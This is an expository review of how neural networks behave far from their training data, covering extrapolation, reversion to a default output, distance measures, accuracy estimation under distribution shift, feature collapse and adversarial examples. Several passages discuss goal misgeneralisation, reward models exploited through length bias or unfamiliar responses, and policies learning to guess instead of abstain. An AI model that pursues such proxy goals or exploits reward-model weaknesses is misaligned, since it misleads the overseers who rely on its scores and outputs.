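A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and the last piece continues beyond the edge of its data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Exactness at Inference* with the curve $x^2$. If a network learns the curve between −3 and 3 and leaves the data with a slope of 6, its output at $x = 6$ is 27, while the true value is 36. They also trained a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. The same continuation can make a classifier highly confident far from its data.

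Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, used the neural tangent kernel to study when this growth occurs. They proved that for infinitely wide, fully connected networks of this kind, some training set always makes the outputs grow without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network prevents this. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread, so very large inputs no longer produce very large signals. This puts an upper limit on the kernel and on the average trained output.

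Small networks behaved as the theory predicts. When trained on a line, a parabola and a sine wave, networks without normalisation continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks to predict a structural measurement of smaller proteins, then tested them on larger ones. The normalised networks explained 50% of the variance and the ordinary one 31%. On new small proteins the figures were 60% and 58%, so a test on proteins of the training size would hardly have distinguished them. They caution that a bounded output is not necessarily right, since some trends do continue.

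### Reversion to the best constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that as inputs with many dimensions, such as images, move away from the training data, the network's output tends towards the best constant guess. This is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if used for every input.

The best constant guess depends on the loss. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the label frequencies, so with ten equally common classes the classifier gives each 10%. For a network trained with squared error, it is the average label. For a network that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, it is the average label with a wide margin of error.

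The experiments covered eight training datasets, with convolutional networks for the images and a small transformer, DistilBERT, for the text.

| Training data | Off-distribution test |
| --- | --- |
| Small photographs in ten classes | The same classes with added corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches and other artistic renditions |
| Product images of household objects | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
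| Living things (one dataset) and non-living things (another) | New subtypes of the same classes |
| Skin-lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled by age | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |

The researchers measured distance by training a simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. For images, the classifier used embeddings from a separate pretrained network. The score doesn't require the labels or the outputs of the network under test, so it largely avoids the circularity of inferring distance from failures. The reviews are an exception, because the researchers enlarged that shift by keeping only misclassified reviews.

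Another weakness is that the score describes a whole test set, so it cannot identify a single strange input. Kang and colleagues also point out that a test set of only one familiar type of image could score high, even though the network handles it well, because the classifier recognises that type.

As the score rose, predictions moved closer to the best constant guess across the datasets, losses and architectures. In the networks that predicted their own uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty rose, as the hypothesis implies. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that unfamiliar inputs make all outputs smaller. The researchers report a trend but no formula for the curve, so the results support a decay towards a default but don't show that it is exponential.

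### Why the signal fades

A typical layer multiplies its input features $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. After training, $W$ responds strongly only to a few directions, and the features of training inputs mostly lie along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the product $W\phi(x)$ is smaller. The next layer weakens the signal again. If each of four layers passed on 60% as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, the unfamiliar signal would end up 13% as strong as the familiar one.

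Once the signal is weak, the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and found that it was close to the best constant guess. They saw the signal shrink similarly in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation. Their mathematical analysis covers a simpler class of networks, in which the final bias depends on the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias approximates the best constant guess only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

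Two exceptions fit this mechanism. For adversarial images, altered to mislead a digit classifier, the features became larger and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. Scattered noise, but not blur, had the same effect on a network that estimates age from faces, and the estimated ages went up. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An input far from the training data can therefore still strongly activate a feature the network relies on. Proxy goals involve the same kind of feature, so reversion may fail in the cases that matter most for goal misgeneralisation.

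### Later tests

The reversion result dates from 2023 and comes from networks far smaller than today's leading models. Rocha and colleagues argue that whether outputs revert or grow without limit depends on the type of network. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, normalisation limits the signals, and a distant input with many dimensions tends to leave little beyond the biases to determine the output. Outputs grow without limit in networks that have none of these constraints, typically when they predict an unbounded quantity from a few input variables. Ziomek and colleagues add that with very many dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles, so a training set that leads to unlimited outputs is very unlikely.

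Transformer outputs can also level off. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) studied models that infer a function from examples in their input. Beyond the training range, the predictions stopped at fixed upper and lower limits, regardless of the true function or the examples given. These limits need not equal the average label, so the result is stronger evidence that outputs level off than that they approach the best constant guess.

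*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) considers models that take a whole labelled table as input and predict the labels of new rows. It derives a limit in which all new rows far enough from the table's data get the same prediction, assuming the model's attention to the table's rows no longer depends on the new row. Accuracy is then the share of new cases that have the predicted label. If the constant prediction is "healthy", the model is correct for 60% of patients in a hospital where 60% are healthy and for 95% in one where 95% are. Accuracy could therefore be higher far from the data than near it.

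A network can stay accurate far from its training data because it learned the right rule. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a ReLU network that learns $|x|$ on an interval containing the corner. It extrapolates with almost no error because the straight pieces it continues are the correct ones. But a network can also stay accurate because its default output happens to suit the new cases, and a curve of accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

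### When the default is harmless

Kang and colleagues showed in 2023 that the choice of loss can make a network's default output cautious. They let a network either classify an image or abstain, with a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$, so the best constant prediction of the rewards favours abstaining. This network abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training, and its reward fell further behind the first network's as the images became less familiar.

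Pretraining changes which examples determine a network's default output. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which required knowledge it lacked. The model could not learn how to work out the answers to those questions, but it could learn which answers were common among them. When the researchers made half of these answers B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached the same even split. On familiar questions, it still favoured the correct letter.

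In an experiment with trivia questions, researchers labelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Putting the same number of "I don't know" labels on random examples did not have this effect, so the model's default answer to unfamiliar questions came from the unfamiliar training examples rather than from the training data as a whole.

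In reinforcement learning, the reward determined whether the model defaulted to guessing or to honestly abstaining on unfamiliar questions. The model earned +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, which made guessing the better choice, but increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0.

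These experiments measured a question's unfamiliarity by how badly the pretrained model answered it, not by an independent measure of distance from the training data. This measurement requires knowing the correct answer. The results show what a model outputs instead of a correct answer when it lacks the knowledge, but they do not give developers a way to tell in advance when this will happen.

The same effect can make a reward model's scores too high. Kang and colleagues trained one to score the factual accuracy of biographies and plot summaries, using responses from GPT-3.5. Some responses contained true facts that the reward model could not check, which raised its default score, so it greatly overestimated unfamiliar responses. They trained a second, "conservative" reward model on responses from its own pretrained base model. Those responses were mostly wrong on topics the base model did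 not know, so the default score was low. Policies trained with the first reward model wrote biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% for the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%.

A network that falls back to a default has usually lost skill rather than misgeneralised its goal. An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun still has to respond to obstacles, so much of what it learned must still influence its actions.

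### Confidence and ranking in a reward model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model's confidence depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose the better response scores 3.5 and the worse one 0.5 on a familiar prompt, and both scores move towards a default of 2 as prompts become less familiar, with the same length scale as in the kernel example.

| Distance | Better response | Worse response | Margin | Confidence in the better response |
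| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 2.55 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 6 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 54% |

The ranking is correct at every distance, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 100% while confidence falls almost to chance. A developer would need to measure both to see that confidence decays without causing errors.

The default score matters when one response is familiar and the other is not. Training on pairs constrains only the differences between scores, so it does not determine the default. If the default is 2, a very unfamiliar response would beat a familiar one that scores 0.5, however bad the unfamiliar one was.

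A small bias can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the worse response is longer and gets an extra 0.2 for length at every distance from the training data. Near the data this hardly matters, because the better response still leads by 2.8. At a distance of about 5.4 the original margin has shrunk to 0.2, and beyond that the worse response scores higher. Accuracy on the pair then drops from 100% to 0%, even though confidence in the better response has only moved from just above 50% to just below it.

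## Ways to measure distance from the training data

In the reward-model example, each prompt's distance from the training data was given. For real inputs, developers have to choose how to measure that distance and check whether their measure predicts errors. Two reasonable measures can rank the same two inputs differently.

### Distances for a single input

The simplest measure is the amount of perturbation, or how much a familiar input has been altered. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) randomly inserts, deletes or replaces words in prompts and responses, and uses the probability of altering a word as the size of the shift. The paper does not claim that scrambled text represents any real shift. It also notes that the original preference label may no longer hold after heavy scrambling, so a drop in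 measured accuracy may partly reflect bad labels.

Most other measures compare embeddings. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the Euclidean distance is $\|u-v\|$ and the cosine distance is

$$1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(10,0)$ are 9 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is zero because they point the same way. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, and cosine distance ignores that difference.

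Mahalanobis distance takes account of how widely the training data vary in each direction:

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average training embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Suppose the average is $(0,0)$ and the covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, so the standard deviation is 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The point $(10,0)$ is further from the average than $(0,4)$ in Euclidean distance (10 against 4), but nearer in Mahalanobis distance ($\sqrt{100/100}=1$ against $\sqrt{16/1}=4$). It is less unusual because it is one standard deviation from the average, while $(0,4)$ is four.

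Mahalanobis distance can also be large when two features that were correlated in training stop varying together, as happens when a proxy goal no longer matches the intended one. Suppose one coordinate represents the position of the coin in CoinRun and the other the position of the end of the level. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation in training is 0.99. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are both 1.4 from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 14.1. A developer could therefore notice that the coin was no longer at the end of the level, provided the embedding represents both positions, but the distance would not show which one the agent would pursue.

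Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a new input to the closest training example, or the average distance to several of the closest. It suits training data that form separate clusters, since a point midway between two clusters may be close to the mean of the data but far from every example. LeVine and colleagues point out that developers do not always release a reward model's training data, so outsiders often cannot compute this distance.

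The energy score requires only the network's outputs. If $z_c$ is a classifier's raw score for class $c$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, the energy is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more familiar input. With two classes, raw scores of $(5,5)$ give an energy of −5.7 and raw scores of $(0,0)$ give −0.7, although both give each class a probability of 50%. Energy can therefore distinguish inputs on which the classifier is equally uncertain. LeVine and colleagues adapt it to reward models by replacing the class scores with the scores of the two responses. One weakness is that preference training does not fix the overall level of the scores for a prompt. Adding 3 to both scores lowers the energy by 3 without changing the preference.

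Gradient similarity is the neural tangent kernel, which estimates how much a training step on one input would change the output at another. Influence functions extend this to a whole training run. With $L$ for the loss and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, the estimate

$$\nabla L(x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

is proportional to how much the loss at $x'$ would rise if training had left out $x$. Of all these measures, gradient and influence similarity come closest to measuring the fading of a training example's influence directly.

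| Measure | What it needs | Main cost | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of perturbation | A familiar original | Almost none | New inputs that are not altered copies |
| Euclidean or cosine distance | The embeddings of two inputs | One pass through the network per input | How widely the training data vary in each direction |
| Mahalanobis distance | The average and covariance of the training embeddings | Estimating the covariance: about 500,000 numbers for 1,000 coordinates | Gaps between clusters |
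| Nearest-neighbour distance | All the training embeddings | A search for every new input | Whether the neighbour's label applies to the new input |
| Energy score | The raw output scores | Almost none | Changes that leave the outputs the same |
| Gradient or influence similarity | The network's weights and the training examples | One gradient per example: 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each | The effect of large changes to the weights |

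### Distances between datasets

Developers often want to know how a system will do on a whole new set of inputs, such as the scans from another hospital. Fréchet distance compares the averages and covariances of two sets of embeddings:

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single coordinate, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the averages are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the distance is $9+1=10$. It takes fairly little compute, but it only captures differences in averages and covariances, so a dataset that forms one cluster can be at distance zero from a dataset that forms two.

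Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel to compare every pair of inputs:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The bars stand for averages over pairs within the first dataset, pairs within the second, and pairs with one input from each. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so large datasets need a lot of computation. The result depends on the kernel's length scale. Suppose each dataset consists of copies of a single point and the kernel is $e^{-d/2}$. The squared discrepancy is 1.26 if the points are 2 apart, and 2.00 if they are either 20 or 40 apart.

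Ben-David and colleagues proposed measuring distance by how easily a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, which is also the idea behind the score that Kang and colleagues used. If the classifier's error rate on held-out inputs is $\varepsilon$, the distance is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. This method requires training another classifier for every new dataset. Once the classifier separates the datasets perfectly, the distance stays at 2 even if the shift increases.

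Distances of this kind lead to mathematical guarantees, but weak ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe the typical result as a limit on how much accuracy can change:

$$|\text{accuracy on familiar data}-\text{accuracy on new data}|\le d$$

If accuracy on familiar data is 95% and the distance is 0.4, accuracy on the new data could be anywhere between 55% and 100%.

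### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Detecting an unfamiliar input is different from predicting a wrong output. A network trained on photographs may label a cartoon dog correctly, and it may mislabel a blurred photograph of a kind that was common in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shifts that preserve the label, such as from photographs to cartoons, from shifts that introduce new classes. If a classifier of cats and dogs receives an airplane, either label it gives will be wrong, so detecting the new class also detects the error. The same measure may predict errors on cartoons poorly, because the classifier may label an unfamiliar cartoon correctly.

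Li and colleagues argue that common measures are unreliable even for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs as unfamiliar. The measure ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the trained classes only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The network could classify its three categories without any features that separate dogs from cats, so the embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped. Confidence has the same weakness, because a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has a feature that distinguished cats from dogs in training.

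The embeddings contain some of the missing information, but it is hard to find. In networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. In one network, however, the 32 best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection of two others worse. Developers would therefore need to know what shift to expect in order to choose which directions to use.

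### Predicting accuracy from dataset distance

In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) tested whether Fréchet distance predicts errors. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise twelve kinds of object. They then made thousands of test sets by replacing the backgrounds of labelled images and altering properties such as brightness and rotation. For both networks, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in distance.

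They fitted a straight line to these generated sets and used it to predict accuracy on real ones.

| Real test set | Actual accuracy | Prediction from distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (digits) | 25% | 26% |
| USPS (digits) | 64% | 50% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86% | 84% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 89% | 83% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93% | 80% |

The Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to recognise but look very different from the training photographs. The Fréchet distance was therefore very large, even though accuracy was the highest of all. A more flexible predictor, which also used the averages and covariances themselves, came closer, predicting 89%.

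Friedman and Chowers (2024) varied distance more finely in *Control+Shift*, using an image generator to make pictures that moved gradually away from the training images. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image grew. That doesn't rule out an exponential, which is also nearly straight over a short range. The slope differed between networks and became gentler when training included altered copies of the images, so no single length scale fits every case. Doubling the number of training images from the same region hardly changed the drop, but training on images from the generator's whole range removed it.

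Even when distance correlates strongly with accuracy over a wide range of shifts, predictions of accuracy can have large errors on particular ones. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) reports Fréchet distances of 223.36 and 224.04 for two test sets from CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults. The distances differ by only 0.3%, but the network's accuracy was 61% on one set and 47% on the other. For another pair, MMD rose only from 87.63 to 88.35 while accuracy fell from 67% to 48%.

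ImageNet-V2 also shows that a small distance doesn't guarantee similar accuracy. Researchers built this test set by closely following the procedure for the original ImageNet. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found it the closest of several variants to the original, with a cosine distance of only 0.0041 in an intermediate layer. Yet Miller and colleagues note that the small differences in such reproductions were enough to change accuracy substantially.

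### Distance against confidence

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) compares dataset distances with methods that use only a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. The simplest method uses average confidence as the estimate of accuracy. Another, the difference of confidences, measures how far average confidence falls between familiar and new data. If it falls from 80% to 65%, the basic version predicts that accuracy will also fall by 15 percentage points.

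They tested twelve ImageNet classifiers. For the distances and the difference of confidences, they fitted a line on artificially altered images and used it to predict accuracy on other kinds of alteration and on natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. They also used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its creators collected to cause errors.

| Average error, in percentage points | Other alterations | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
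| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change in accuracy | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | above 9.2 | above 47.6 |
| MMD | below 7.6 | 10 | above 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

Fréchet distance did as well as the difference of confidences on other alterations but worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts. The domain-classifier distance was not significantly better than assuming no change on natural shifts. The failure on ImageNet-A resembles goal misgeneralisation in that a classifier that relies on a misleading feature can be confident and wrong, and a policy that pursues a proxy goal need not be uncertain about how to act.

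### Predicting from other models

Miller and colleagues trained thousands of models and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data, without measuring the distance between the two kinds of data. They used an axis scale that stretches the values near 0% and 100%. On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, which explained 99.6% of the variance for ImageNet-V2 and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the number of training images usually moved a model along the line.

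Their theoretical explanation uses two classes whose data form round clouds in a space with many dimensions. A shift changes the distance between the clouds and their spread, and pushes them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the direction a linear classifier relies on, so the push barely affects accuracy. If the clouds move 30% closer together and keep the same spread, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to about 92%, and one with 84% drops to about 76%. The argument fails if someone chooses the direction with knowledge of the classifier.

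The line also fits poorly under some ordinary shifts. For CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, it explained only 44% of the variance. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, that rose to 93%, as the theory suggests. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test data come from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data.

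Researchers need correct labels for the new data to draw the accuracy line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often two models give the same answer, which doesn't require labels. On the shifts where the accuracy line fitted well, agreement followed a line with almost the same slope and position, so researchers could use the agreement line to estimate accuracy. Where the accuracy line fitted poorly, the agreement line did too, so a poorly fitting agreement line gives some warning that the method has failed.

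### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive of the recent comparisons, tested 12 measures that need no labels for the new data. It argues that confidence should be combined with how widely a model spreads its predictions across the classes, because a model that confidently puts every new image in the same class has probably failed. The best measure overall was the nuclear norm, which adds up the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities and rescales the total. With ten classes, a model that is 100% confident in every prediction scores 1 if its predictions are spread evenly across the classes, but 0.32 if they are all for the same class.

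For individual models tested on many corrupted versions of ImageNet, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variance in accuracy on average, compared with 87% for the difference of confidences. For one network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 97% and 54%. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues ranked many models on the same new data. The correlations below compare each ranking with the true one. "Thresholded confidence" is the share of new images on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equalled the model's accuracy on those images.

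| Test data | Average energy | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.23 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The two confidence measures fail on noise and on the new hospital, the same kinds of shift on which accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide. The nuclear norm does much better on both, but it is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, so it becomes less reliable when the new data contain far more of some classes than others. It is also computed from the model's outputs and does not measure distance from the training data, so its success is not evidence for a similarity-decay law.

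All 12 measures depend on the predictions of the model under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this makes them unreliable when a shift biases those predictions, and proposes using a second, more general model as a check. Importance weighting instead reuses labels from familiar data. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on daytime photographs and 60% accurate on night-time ones. If half the new photographs were taken at night, the estimate is 75%, whatever the mix in the old data. The method has nothing to reweight if the old data contain no night-time photographs.

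Importance weighting also assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption as common among methods that estimate performance without new labels. It fails in the example of Alice's assistant, because the pandemic changes the right response to the same request.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *ODD* (2025), which compares methods designed to estimate accuracy without overestimating it, also includes tests on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. Its method's estimates were closer to the true accuracy than those of the earlier method Dis², but were somewhat more often too high. Both methods overestimated accuracy much less often than older ones.

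The image results do not apply directly to reward models. A reward model chooses between two responses whose order is arbitrary, so the spread of its choices between "first" and "second" tells us little. Its confidence can still be measured, but it can mislead, as in the earlier example of length bias. LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on reward models, but they used it to detect unfamiliar text rather than to predict errors.

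### Fitting a distance to behaviour

If researchers choose a distance measure because it makes accuracy fall smoothly, the smooth fall is not evidence for a similarity-decay law. They could make almost any pattern of failures look smooth by placing the failures far from the training data. This circularity objection applies to psychological maps built from people's responses and to a matrix of feature similarities fitted to the behaviour of trained agents.

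The usual reply is that researchers can fit the distance on some cases and then predict others. This answers the objection if they fix the distance and the length scale before they see the new results, and if the new cases differ enough from the old ones. Guillory and colleagues grouped similar alterations together so that the test would not include shifts closely related to those used for fitting. Fréchet distance still passed on unseen alterations but failed on natural shifts. The difference of confidences did better on ImageNet-A when they fitted it on natural shifts instead of artificial ones, with the average error falling from 38.9 to 29.3 points. Success on held-out cases therefore supports a law for similar kinds of shift, but gives much less reason to trust it for other kinds.

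Embeddings raise a related problem even when the distance is not fitted to behaviour. If they come from the network under test, two situations that the network fails to distinguish will be close together, as the cats and dogs were. Embeddings from a separate network avoid this, but they may reflect differences that do not affect the network under test.

### Distance between reward functions

A distance between inputs measures how much the situation has changed. KL divergence from a starting policy measures how much the policy has changed. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, measures how differently two reward functions score the same situations. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, use a simple form of it:

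$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of rewards. The distance is 0 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Doubling every reward in one set, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the distance.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models to score progress in text-based tasks, then measured the distance between their scores and the true rewards. For a model trained on science experiments, this distance was 0.31 on that task and 0.71 on block-stacking, which means its block-stacking scores were essentially unrelated to progress. For a model trained on block-stacking, it was 0.47 on both tasks. An ordinary distance between the two tasks is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why only the first model did worse on the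 task it wasn't trained on.

EPIC also depends on the situations in which researchers compare the rewards. Suppose Alice makes the same request before and during the pandemic, and her assistant can either book a restaurant or arrange a video call. Before the pandemic, the intended and proxy rewards are both 1 for the restaurant and 0 for the call, so the EPIC distance is 0. During the pandemic, the intended reward becomes 0 for the restaurant and 1 for the call, but the proxy reward does not change, so the EPIC distance is 1, its maximum.

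## Neural representations that break the law's assumptions

Most of the distances that developers can compute between situations come from a network's embeddings. Such a distance can predict behaviour only if the representation has certain properties:

- Inputs that are close together get similar outputs.
- Different situations get different embeddings.
- The trained response weakens far from the data.
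- A step of a given length has about the same effect in every direction.
- The space stays the same during training.
- The distance reflects the features that matter to the intended goal.

Trained networks can violate each of the law's assumptions. There are fixes for some of these violations, but most of the evidence about them comes from image classifiers.

### Small changes with large effects

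An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's output. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a small colour image, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If we randomly raise or lower each pixel value by 0.1, the score typically moves by about 0.055. If we instead raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, every change increases the score, which rises by 3.07. Both altered images are equally far from the original, but the second alteration moves the score about 55 times as much.

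Real networks are not linear, but an attacker can find similar changes by following the gradient. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) applies this attack to CIFAR-10 test images, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary classifier was almost 100% confident on the altered images, compared with 95% on the originals. In about 97% of random pairs of an altered and an original image, it was more confident on the altered one, so low confidence would not have revealed the attack.

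The standard repair is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the most harmful change to each training image within a fixed limit, then trains the network to give the changed image its original label. In 2018, Hein and colleagues knew of no other practical defence that had survived later attacks, except methods with mathematical guarantees, which worked reasonably well only for small networks. Adversarial training makes outputs more stable within the chosen limit, but only for the kind of change the developer searched for.

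A generalisation gradient measured on randomly chosen inputs describes the average direction and can miss a few directions in which the length scale is much shorter. This is a particular problem for reward models, because policy training searches for high-scoring responses and may find them in those directions.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar embeddings

In feature collapse, very different inputs get nearly the same embedding, as the dogs and cats did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary network learned to separate the clusters by squeezing the plane almost into a line, so a point from an unrelated part of the plane landed on top of one of the clusters.

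Some training methods encourage this. Deep kernel learning feeds a network's embeddings into a Gaussian process, a relative of kernel regression that also estimates uncertainty. Its loss includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of the table of kernel values between training points. For two points with kernel value $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$, ignoring noise. It falls from 0.75 at $k=0.5$ to 0.19 at $k=0.9$, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving embeddings together.

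The usual repair builds the network from residual blocks of the form $x+g(x)$ and limits how much $g$ can stretch distances. *Spectral normalisation* does this by rescaling each weight matrix according to its largest stretching factor. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $\alpha$, with $\alpha<1$, then after $m$ blocks

$$(1-\alpha)^m\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^m\,\|x-x'\|$$

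where $h(x)$ is the embedding. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) still relies on this result. With ten blocks and $\alpha=0.1$, the distance between two embeddings is between 35% and 259% of the distance between the inputs. With $\alpha=0.5$, it can be anywhere from 0.1% to 5,767%, which is hardly a guarantee.

For most image networks even this guarantee fails. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no network can satisfy the lower limit if its embedding has fewer dimensions than its input. The network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, so from any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many such steps can lead to a very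 different image with nearly the same embedding. Smith and colleagues suggest that the method still helps for another reason. Under certain conditions, the blocks preserve differences between blurred versions of two images, and these differences survive when the network reduces the image's resolution.

The repair improved the detection of unfamiliar images. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two versions of deep kernel learning on CIFAR-10 and used their uncertainty to detect photographs of house numbers. Without the constraint, the two versions gave a random house number higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image 50% and 88% of the time. With it, both did so 96% of the time. The researchers also changed the architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection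 against collapse to the residual connections. It also found that features could still collapse even when the network had to reconstruct its input.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) objects that tighter limits on how much a function stretches distances can make collapse worse, because a function that stretches them less also packs its outputs more closely around their average. This is true of absolute distances, but halving every embedding would also shrink those distances without changing the ratios between them.

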